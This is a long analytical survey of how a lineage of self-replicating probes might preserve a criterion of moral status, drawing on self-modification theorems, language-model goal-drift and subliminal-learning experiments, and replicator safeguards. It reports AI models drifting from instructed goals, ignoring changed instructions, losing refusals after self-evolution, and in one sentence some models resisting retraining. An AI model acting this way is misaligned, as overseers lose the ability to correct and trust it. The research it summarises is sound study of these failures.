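Papers published in 2025 and 2026 prove that some idealised agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. Nobody has proved the same for an agent that has limited time to think and whose successors learn.

Demski and colleagues obtained the clearest positive results, which they present as mathematical sketches. They build on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility can act without proof, so the Löbian obstacle does not block it directly. They then ask when an updateless agent would prefer to rewrite itself.

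If only outward behaviour matters, an agent that chooses its entire policy at once never does better by rewriting itself, because a policy without rewriting could produce the same behaviour. But this agent decides everything in advance, so it never has to trust a successor that reasons for itself.

An agent that chooses one action at a time must trust its later choices, and it can fail to coordinate with them. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory erased, and chooses again. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Probes in a lineage could similarly settle on a worse reading of the criterion because each expected the others to use it.

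Their main theorem excludes such problems by assumption. It shows that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if each rewrite changes only one response and cannot trigger further rewrites. A redesigned reader, by contrast, changes a probe's response to many situations at once. The theorem also assumes that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. Because the theorem rules out only a strict preference, the agent may still make any rewrite that it rates as equally good.

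*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, tries to remove the assumption of perfect estimates. It lets the agent learn from experience and argues that the average advantage the agent sees in rewriting itself shrinks to zero over time. That average can shrink to zero even if the agent occasionally makes serious mistakes, and for a probe one mistake may be permanent. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent cannot learn the value of a rewrite that permanently changes it, because it never sees all the consequences. One version of the note's argument also requires the agent to explore, which for a probe might mean trying actions that harm moral patients.

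*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. For a long lineage, the remaining doubt adds to the loss rate *u*. A parent that is rightly 99.9 per cent sure of each redesign accepts a loss rate of one in a thousand, which is far too high for a lineage of 10,000 generations.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every change that improves a program and reject every change that does not, if the gate must always reach a decision and handle every possible program. The proof constructs a program that contains a copy of its own code and the gate's. When run, this program computes whether the gate would accept it as a replacement for a program that does nothing useful. It then does nothing useful if the gate accepts it and performs the task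 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they may err up to a third of the time.

This result is less damaging to a lineage designed mainly to preserve what it has. A gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one, and a gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof of safety is equally safe, though it misses many improvements. Makers who care more about the criterion than about better mining machines could accept that loss. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive a system's next rewrite. He concludes more broadly that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a probe does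 not need an answer in every case if it can decline rewrites it cannot check. He also argues that supervision by another machine cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would have to be a general intelligence itself and would also need auditing. Neighbouring probes that inspected one another's redesigns would face the same difficulty.

Tests with a time limit are more practical than proofs, and Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be completely reliable about the score on such a test. But they also construct a series of changes that each raise the test score while lowering the true score. For example, suppose the test uses artificial mats that withdraw over two months, and each redesign of the reader sharpens its images but shortens the period over which it compares them, from a year to 300 days, then 200, then 100. Each redesign passes because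 the reader recognises the artificial mats more reliably, but the reader also stops recognising some of the slower organisms that the test does not include.

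## Experiments on value change in AI models

The theorems about self-modification concern agents that have explicit goals and can foresee what each rewrite will do. Current AI models have no explicit goals of this kind, because their dispositions are encoded in learned weights. Researchers can still run these models for long periods, let them learn from experience or use them to train successors, and measure how their behaviour changes.

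### Agents under competing pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the share portfolio of an invented investment firm. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, set the goal as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. In each simulated quarter, the model bought and sold shares while receiving news stories and emails that promoted the other goal. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the model put into shares that served its goal under this pressure than without it, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift).

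The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other, greatly reduced drift. With either prompt, the model's conduct changed even though the instruction stayed in its input word for word throughout the run.

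In a harder test, the models had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Most models were worse at selling the shares they already held than at buying the right new ones. A probe that finds mats in a pit it has started digging faces a similar task, because it must stop work under way.

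Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message repeating one token, most drift scores fell well below their earlier levels. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own past behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

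Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with a more explicit prompt, and none showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the stated goal. When the earlier run included 32 quarters under a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

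An offspring that reads its parent's working log could inherit drift in this way even if its criterion and weights were perfect copies. One precaution would be to pass on the parent's measurements but not its record of decisions. But the size of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated hospital queue where insured patients had to be put first, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

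Imitating past behaviour can also stop a model from adopting a correction. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A probe that imitates its past behaviour might receive a better criterion of moral status by radio, store it correctly and still act as before.

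Training also affects which instructions a model keeps following. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, values the models already favoured strongly. Violations tended to increase over a run. A model would probably follow a written criterion of moral status for longer if its training already inclined it to agree with that criterion.

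### Agents that learn from experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of agents that changed their own memory, weights, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it learned. In another, an automatic search rearranged the steps that an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B used to solve coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful programs.

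| What changed | Result | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

To counter the effect of memory, the researchers instructed the model to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the step that combined several draft answers. Each remedy restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The seemingly harmless combining step tended to select the most detailed draft, which could be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

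Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates coding tasks and learns by solving them, also made every model tested less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only slightly, from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

Changes in memory can be more sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-updating agents, includes this kind of failure, in which an agent turns a shortcut that helped in one situation into a general habit.

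These experiments tested caution about harmful requests, not judgments of moral status. But the agents' ordinary tasks did not reward that caution, just as mining would not reward a probe for recognising moral patients. If probes pass on only the original description, each offspring starts without the habits its parent acquired. The first 50 rounds of the refund experiment suggest that a parent could still change its behaviour abruptly after centuries of good conduct.

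Arike and colleagues cite research by others that found some models try to prevent retraining from changing their values.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A parent that trains its offspring's network on mining plans might also pass on traits unrelated to mining. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that never mention them, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and filtered out any output that was not a list of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists and asked it to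 name its favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers from a model that had received no such instruction.

The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma 3 4B, but hardly at all in Ministral 8B. It also varied by trait. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control, but students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much in detecting the panda preference, because a statistical classifier could barely distinguish that teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50.

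Other work extends the effect beyond simple preferences and lists of numbers:

- *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on unrelated data from a teacher with that skill.
- *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes faithful paraphrases that strongly transmitted two of five traits in GPT-4.1 nano.
- Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge model could pass on a preference merely by scoring the student's answers.
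- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait can also shift related traits in the student.

If these effects carry over to larger systems, a parent probe that graded its offspring's mining plans could change the offspring's judgments about moral patients without either probe showing any sign of it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer to a shift in the student's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The teacher's instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and imitating the teacher's output shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers reversed the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Different models represent concepts along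 different directions, which would explain why the transfer usually fails between them. Hintze's child networks started from random weights, so this mechanism would probably not affect them.

Researchers disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. With one low-rank setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

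Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, though they consider this dependence part of the mechanism and not an artefact. The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues used low-rank training too, so it can't show whether the effect occurs without it. Cloud's main experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

As a precaution, a parent could therefore train all of its offspring's weights or start from an unrelated model. It could also leave out the parts of the data that carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens in each sequence carry about two thirds of the measured signal for a preference for owls, and earlier work found that ignoring such tokens in training weakens the transfer. But finding them requires knowing which trait to look for, and a parent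 would not have detected a slight alteration in its own criterion.

### Chains of trained successors

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed subliminal learning over ten generations. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each copy generated lists of numbers, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy then generated the numbers used to train the next generation.

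When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls in every answer. Their immediate successors did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their first models produced plenty of usable number lists, so these rates do not describe an average chain.

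Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had shifted in the direction associated with the owl preference. After ten generations, the shift was still about 57 per cent as large as in the first model of the chain. It shrank by about 7 per cent each time the number of generations doubled. If this continued, 45 per cent of the first model's shift would remain after 100 generations and about 27 per cent after 10,000, but ten generations are far too few to justify such an extrapolation. Behaviour may also fade faster than the shift in activations. Mentions of owls were falling by about 7 per cent per generation towards the end, and at that rate they would drop to 1 per cent of answers in another 42 generations.

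A parent can also train its offspring on text that openly expresses a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including flattery, hostility to humanity and superstitious optimism. When each generation started from the original model and trained on its predecessor's text, the trait usually held steady or faded. With enough training data, one trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. Traits rarely grew stronger, and when they did, the text usually became less coherent. In experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

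However, traits could grow to an extreme when Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their predecessors' answers to the original model's and let each generation keep its predecessor's weights. Restarting every generation from the original model mostly prevented this, and any remaining growth stopped after the second cycle. For a probe lineage, the equivalent would be to store the first probe's weights under an error-correcting code and train every offspring from those.

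Restarting also discards what earlier generations learned. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that in an unchanging simulated world, models that inherited their predecessors' weights accumulated facts over generations. When facts changed, those models lost accuracy four times as fast as restarted models because they kept outdated knowledge. But in late generations, the restarted models' added error in predicting a word was more than twice as large for rare words as for common ones. The same weakness would threaten a probe's knowledge of possible moral patients, because the probe seldom meets them.

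The longest of these chains is 20 generations, whereas a lineage that crosses the Galaxy in short hops goes through about 10,000. Chains this short could not reveal a loss of one in a thousand per generation. Over ten generations such a loss would add up to about 1 per cent, which is too small to detect in the 60 answers that Vo and colleagues collected from each model in a chain.

People also chose which models would have successors, and no model gained or lost successors because of its traits. These experiments can therefore measure changes caused by training but not the selection that favours probes without a criterion. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) adds selection in a simplified simulated economy. Agents that simply gave resources to humans soon lost out to selfish mutants, and rules for enforcing generosity delayed this outcome but did not prevent it. Because the agents follow invented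 rules, the simulation supports the population models but adds no evidence about trained systems.

### Rewriting a text again and again

A lineage might also pass on its criterion by having each probe restate it, for example when translating it into a new programming language or summarising how earlier probes applied it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies similar chains, in which one model after another rewrites a text, and reports that the texts tend to drift towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. This tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length. Such errors do not cancel out, because every rewriting can push the text the same way.

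*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) examined chains of translation and found that small changes in wording or fact accumulated. Chains that involved more languages or models often distorted the text further. Restrictive instructions and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, reduced the distortion but did not prevent it entirely.

Suppose the original criterion covers "any system that accepts a loss to avoid damage, in proportion to what is at stake". One probe might restate this as "any creature that makes sacrifices to protect itself from danger", and the next as "any creature that defends itself". Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the last could exclude the mats, which retreat and go hungry instead of defending themselves. Copying the original sentences exactly avoids this problem. If a probe needs a translation,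 it can translate the original instead of its parent's version.

### Judgments about animals

The experiments described so far used traits such as a love of owls because these are easy to measure. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) offers evidence about moral status itself. It compares how well 17 models recognise speciesism (discrimination based on species) and how often they judge it morally wrong.

Later models did not consistently give animals more consideration. An earlier Llama model judged the use of animals to be wrong in 53.1 per cent of cases, and the later Llama 4 Maverick did so in 42.6 per cent. Repeated tests of the same model typically varied by about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the use wrong in only 22.8 per cent of cases. Judgments also depended on why people used the animals. Overall, the models condemned the use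 of animals for fur in 49 per cent of cases and for meat in 28 per cent.

Recognition and condemnation of speciesism can also move in opposite directions. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was 11 per cent less accurate at recognising speciesism than its chat counterpart, DeepSeek V3, but showed 8 per cent more moral consideration for animals. A lineage that checked only whether its probes could recognise relevant cases would miss a change in how the probes judged those cases.

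The comparison cannot show which part of training caused these differences, because model versions differ in many ways at once. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) isolates instruction tuning, the stage that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant. On the paper's own scale of distance, this stage shifted the general values of Llama 3.1 8B more than 30 times as far as those of Llama 2 7B. The paper did not measure views on moral status, but its result suggests that changing only the training method could substantially change the values of probes in a lineage.

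### Checking a criterion held in weights

A criterion stored in a network's learned weights has no separate text to compare with the original, and a hash can confirm only an exact copy. Retraining may change nearly every weight, and comparing the new weights with the parent's is not enough to tell whether the network would still recognise the mats.

The makers could store a set of test cases with the first probe's verdicts and have every new network judge the same cases. The tests should require the network to act, not just state its rule. Arike and colleagues found that models' statements about their goals largely matched their drift, but several models in the study by Menon and colleagues identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

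Tests should also vary the circumstances. The tenth-generation models in Vo and colleagues' experiment mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers with the usual system prompt, but in none of 180 without it. Conversely, a new probe could apply the criterion during tests in the factory but not at a mining site. One test before launch is not enough either, since the customer-service agent changed abruptly after 50 steady rounds.

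Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a network makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Establishing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million cases. A probe could simulate that many, but, as with the artificial mats, only for kinds of patient its makers had foreseen.

Measuring activations can reveal changes that behavioural tests miss. In the models that never mentioned owls without the system prompt, Vo and colleagues still found an activation shift 26 to 29 per cent as large as that in the first models. They then took the overall difference in activations between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original's activations. At the strongest setting, this made the original mention owls in 18.9 per cent of answers without the system prompt.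 The difference could therefore produce the trait to some extent and was not merely a side effect of training.

The makers could likewise record the first probe's network activations on a fixed set of cases and store them under an inherited hash. Offspring trained from the same starting weights could compare their activations with this record. But Vo and colleagues needed models with a known owl preference to find the relevant direction, and a comparison direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings. If a later probe used a different network design, its activations might not correspond to the first probe's.

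Even a close match would not show which things a network classifies as moral patients. A descendant probe could represent the concept of a moral patient as strongly as the first probe did and still apply it only to organisms that move fast enough to be noticed.

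## Engineering proposals for holding lineages to one criterion

Engineers have proposed several safeguards for self-replicating machines, mostly to prevent runaway growth or mutation. Some of these could also help preserve a criterion of moral status. The criterion can change in four ways, through damage to the description, faults in the constructor or reader, self-modification, and selection. Each safeguard protects against only some of these, so a lineage would need several at once, and some of them conflict.

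### Ellery and Eiben's layers

Ellery and Eiben modelled their plan for lunar replicators on the Royal Navy's air defences, in which fighters, two ranges of missile and rapid-fire guns each deal with whatever gets past the layer before. Their plan has six layers:

- one central factory builds every replicator, so no machine in the field can reproduce;
- Earth controls the supply of salt, which is scarce on the Moon and which the machines need to make clear glass, silicone plastics and some magnets;
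- a depot at the lunar south pole controls tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which they need for motors, tool steel and light sensors;
- the weights of the machines' neural networks stay fixed after manufacture;
- the machines can receive messages but not send them to one another, so they cannot pool their computing power;
- error-correcting codes protect the description.

Ellery and Eiben reject the central factory as impractical because it gives up most of the advantages of self-replication. The two supply controls work only near home. They note that the salt control would already fail on Mars, and any such control needs someone nearby to notice a fault and cut off the supply. Makers of interstellar probes could imitate these controls with a part that no probe can manufacture. If the first probe carried a kilogram of some special material and each descendant needed a milligram, the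 lineage would end after a million probes. But the shortage would stop sound probes as well as faulty ones.

Three layers remain: codes, fixed weights and receive-only radios. For interstellar probes, Ellery kept only the codes in 2022, but the other two do not depend on being near Earth. Receive-only radios stop a probe from spreading a changed criterion to its neighbours, but they also stop probes from warning one another.

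### Fixed weights

In Ellery and Eiben's design, a 3D printer builds each pre-trained neural network as an analogue circuit. Each artificial neuron adds its input voltages and switches its output when the total passes a threshold. They have built a two-neuron circuit of this kind that steers a desktop robot around obstacles. A probe with such circuits could not learn a new interpretation of the criterion during its thousand years at a site. It could still alter the weights it passes on, unless the memory that holds them is read-only.

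They concede that printed circuits vary. If a connection is meant to pass 50 per cent of a signal but passes only 48, the machine must adjust it, and a machine that can adjust its own weights can also learn.

One solution would be to restrict the information that the adjustment uses. The factory could apply a known voltage to each connection, compare the output with the value in the description, trim the connection and seal it. Nothing the probe had experienced would affect the result. Because the target comes from the description and not from the parent's circuit, errors would not build up over the generations. Each connection would still have some error, and in a large network these errors could combine to change a borderline verdict. The circuits would also age, so the probe would occasionally have to unseal the connections and trim them again.

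A reader with fixed weights cannot learn from unfamiliar organisms, which are the ones it is most likely to misjudge. Ellery and Eiben consider a compromise in which designers allow learning but steer it, for example by building knowledge into the network beforehand. They doubt that this would work and consider partial control more dangerous than none, because it gives "an illusion of control". This seems too pessimistic for makers who will launch in any case, since steering that halved the loss rate *u* would double the number of generations for which a given share of lineages keeps the criterion. The warning does apply to makers who would launch only because they thought their control was complete.

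### A limit on generations

Human cells in culture stop dividing after about 50 divisions because the protective caps on their chromosomes, called telomeres, lose 50 to 200 DNA letters at each division and eventually become too short. Ellery's 2022 paper proposes a mechanical version of this limit. The memory that holds the description has a tail of blank memory cells. The parent physically removes one memory cell from its own tail before building an offspring, then gives the offspring a tail of the same reduced length. When the tail runs out, neither can reproduce. Ellery prefers removing a memory cell to lowering a stored number because the physical change is more robust.

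If each probe builds two offspring per generation, it needs a second counter to stop it after two. Ellery compares a failure of this counter to cancer, because the probe could then reproduce without limit. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus that activates when a probe starts on a third offspring. The virus would replace the weights of the probe's neural networks with ones that only output their own values. Setting all the weights to zero would be simpler, but metal whiskers might grow across the broken connections.

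A tail of 24 cells matches Ellery's estimate of the generations needed to fill the Galaxy. With hops of 5 light years, though, it would end the expansion 120 light years from home. A lineage would need about 10,000 cells to cross the Galaxy in such hops. Ellery (2025) recounts an argument by Sagan and Newman that unrestrained probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations and number about 10⁴⁷. Of the two limits, only the 24-cell one would prevent this runaway growth.

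The limit helps preserve the criterion only by ending a lineage before too many losses build up. If the makers will accept a loss in one lineage in a hundred, they should set the limit at about 0.01/*u* generations, where *u* is the loss rate per generation. If *u* is one in a thousand, the limit is ten generations, or 50 light years in hops of 5 light years. The makers would need to know *u* before launch to choose the limit, and they have no good way to measure it for a reader that will meet unknown organisms.

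Selection strongly favours a broken counter, because a probe with one can keep copying itself after all the others have stopped. Filling the Galaxy in 24 generations takes about 282 billion copies. If the counter fails once in a billion copies, about 280 probes will found lineages with no limit on copying. Their criterion may be sound at first, but it must then survive an unlimited number of copies.

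The limit also conflicts with long-term protection of inhabited worlds. A parent's tail shortens along with its offspring's, so a probe that rebuilds its factory every 5,000 years would use up 24 cells in 120,000 years. Any rival could then take the site and ignore the moral patients living nearby.

### Making replication depend on the criterion

Freitas and Merkle suggest a checksum that would halt construction if the description contained an error. But the program that runs the check is separate from the constructor, so a probe that lost the program could keep building. Makers could fix this weakness by encrypting the constructor's instructions with a key computed from the two-sentence criterion. If one bit of the criterion changed, the probe would compute a different key and the instructions would decrypt to nonsense.

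They could protect part of the reader in a similar way. They could record, say, 256 cases, including a year of images of the artificial mat, and use the first probe's yes-or-no verdicts as the answer key. Each new probe would have to match every verdict before it could build anything. A probe whose reader compared images over only ten days would misjudge the mat and so could not build any successors. Recorded cases do not test the cameras, so the factory would need physical models for that.

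Selection would then help preserve whatever the cases cover, as it preserved the bacterial switch whose gene the cells needed to survive. But some sound probes will fail. A reader with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each case would misjudge at least one of the 256 about 23 per cent of the time, so the makers would have to allow repeated attempts.

A probe could still pass the test in the factory and ignore its verdicts at the mine, or misjudge organisms unlike any in the test cases. A probe that can redesign its offspring could also give them an unencrypted copy of the instructions. If a single wrong verdict locked it out, it could change one answer at a time until the key worked. Random damage is unlikely to produce either workaround, because both take several coordinated steps.

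Makers could also try to ensure that nearly any change to a probe's design would stop it from working. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's view that human designs tend to be this brittle, because they contain precise patterns that break easily. Ellery and Eiben add that a description specifying each part directly is more brittle than a program from which a machine grows. Brittleness would protect the criterion only if losing the criterion also broke the machine. Linking the two has a drawback, though. Freitas and Merkle warn that a replicator can acquire new features more easily if its parts serve several unrelated functions, as a chemical sensor would if both the reader and the refinery used it.

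### Keeping the description outside the probe

Freitas and Merkle also discuss replicators that do not contain their own description. In a "broadcast architecture", an outside source transmits instructions that the replicators carry out. Parents do not copy the description, so they cannot pass on copying errors, and the makers can halt all construction by ending the broadcast. A probe would also have no stored plan to redesign.

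At a thousand bits per second, Freitas's 9-trillion-bit description would take about 285 years to transmit, which fits within a 1,000-year generation. Signal strength is a greater problem. A signal is 100 million times weaker at 50,000 light years than at 5, so the makers would need either an immense transmitter or a chain of relay stations, which could introduce copying errors. They would also have to keep the transmitter running as long as the lineage reproduced.

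A simpler system would broadcast only the two sentences and the 256-bit hash of the full description. At one bit per second, the message would take 24 minutes to send, and the makers could repeat it indefinitely. Because the message never changes, a copy that left home 50,000 years ago would be as useful as a new one. A probe could use it to restore a damaged criterion or to discover that an ancestor had altered the description. The broadcast would not prevent wear in the reader, and a stranger with a stronger transmitter could send a different message.

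### Launching directly to many stars

Makers can also reduce the number of times probes copy themselves. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose launching a very large number of probes from the Solar System to other galaxies. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, which would carry only the fuel they need to slow down. They assume the payload is a 30-gram replicator, although they accept Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to begin colonising the whole reachable universe.

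*[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* summarises a plan in which the home system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then replicates and sends probes to every star in its galaxy. If the makers build each intergalactic probe from the original description, and that probe builds a factory that makes all the probes for its galaxy, a probe at a distant star is only two copying steps from the original.

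The number rises if replicators multiply by copying one another. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. Producing that many replicators from one takes 38 doublings, and they would be up to 39 copyings from the original. That is still far fewer than 10,000, but to keep the depth at two, the makers must ensure that replicators build factories instead of copying themselves.

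To reach only the stars of the Milky Way, the makers could launch a probe to each one from home, so that every probe was a direct copy of the original. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's formula for fusion rockets, a 500-tonne replicator that has to brake from a tenth of the speed of light needs a launch mass of about 1,640 tonnes. Accelerating 250 billion of these would take less than six days of the Sun's entire output, not counting losses in the launchers. The makers would first have to build collectors around much of the Sun, but they could inspect every probe before it left.

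Direct launch prevents faults from accumulating across generations. If the probes never reproduce after arrival, it also removes the selective disadvantage *s*, because obeying the criterion cannot reduce their number of offspring. But a probe bound for a star 50,000 light years away must fly for 500,000 years without spare parts. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can stay inert on a long interstellar flight, they can probably do so on a longer one. They also suggest storing the description very densely in a diamond, with two isotopes of carbon representing 0 and 1. One gram could hold more than five billion copies of Freitas's description, though nobody can yet make such a diamond.

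Probes can also explore without copying themselves. Bjørk (2007) calculated in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* that 200 probes with eight subprobes each would take 15.2 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the Galaxy's habitable zone. Such a fleet could not lose its criterion through copying, but each probe would have to keep its memory and reader working for millions of years.

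### Checking by neighbours

Probes that can transmit could check one another. A question and its answer take 10 years over 5 light years, or about 1 per cent of a 1,000-year generation. Over 50,000 light years they take 100,000 years, during which a lineage hopping 5 light years at a time would produce about 95 generations. Regular checks are therefore practical between neighbours but not with the home system.

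Neighbouring probes could compare their descriptions by exchanging hashes, and their readers by exchanging recordings of difficult organisms. Suppose five probes vote on each question, and each has the same independent chance of having lost the criterion. If that chance is 1 per cent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes. At 10 per cent, it is wrong in 0.9 per cent of votes, and at 60 per cent, in 68 per cent of them. Voting therefore repairs losses while they are rare, but once most probes have changed, it spreads the change to the rest.

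Probes that have lost the criterion tend to be close together, because the descendants of one faulty probe settle the same region of the Galaxy. Voting among neighbours could correct a single changed probe among sound ones, but a large group of changed probes would survive because most of its members have only changed neighbours.

A better rule would give the original priority over the majority, so that one probe whose description matches the first probe's hash would outweigh four that agree on something else. The lineage would need a trustworthy source for that hash, such as the broadcast from home. Neighbours would have to check one another's readers against the first probe's recorded verdicts. Freitas and Merkle advise against letting different kinds of replicators exchange genetic information. Following that advice, neighbours would only report a mismatch, and the faulty probe would restore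 the criterion from its own protected store.

If the faulty probe ignored the report, its neighbours could try to stop it by force. A probe 5 light years away would learn of an offence after 5 years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, need another 50 to arrive. That would be soon enough to interrupt work on a factory that takes 500 years to build, but perhaps too late to save the mats. The neighbour could not catch any offspring that had already left at the same speed.

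Policing also uses material that could go into offspring. A probe that left policing to its neighbours would reproduce faster, so selection would act against policing as well as against the criterion. If most probes in a region had already changed their criterion, the ones that policed might attack those that still followed the original.

### Could values be locked in?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, could keep an institution's values stable for millions of years or longer. Error-correcting codes would preserve a detailed record of the values, and AI systems would interpret and enforce it. Unlike human officials, these systems need not age or hand over to successors with different views. If an AI system's goals were in a separate file, the institution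 would only need to protect that file. If they were spread throughout the system, the institution could store the whole system and restart an early copy whenever it suspected a change.

A probe could use this last method by storing the first probe's reader and giving each doubtful case to a fresh copy. The copy would have none of the habits that later probes had acquired, but it would still depend on cameras and processors that the lineage had built since, and those might give it ten days of images instead of a year's worth.

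The lock-in argument assumes an institution powerful enough to defend itself against every rival. In a lineage spread over 50,000 light years, no central institution could respond in time, so copies at each site would have to enforce the values. Finnveden concedes that error correction cannot recover data from a magnetic disk that has lost all its magnetism. He adds that some institutions might not find stability worth the investment, either because they value the near future more, as Kowald's impatient makers would, or because they do not mind the most likely kinds of drift. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his series of essays. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and had only informal notes by Riedel to support it.

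In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that a future civilisation will preserve its goals. One reason to expect it is that rational agents have a strong motive to protect their goals, as Omohundro argued. Another is that digital minds, unlike people, could copy themselves exactly and return to earlier states. Once a civilisation had learned to preserve its goals, it would probably continue until a strong outside force intervened.

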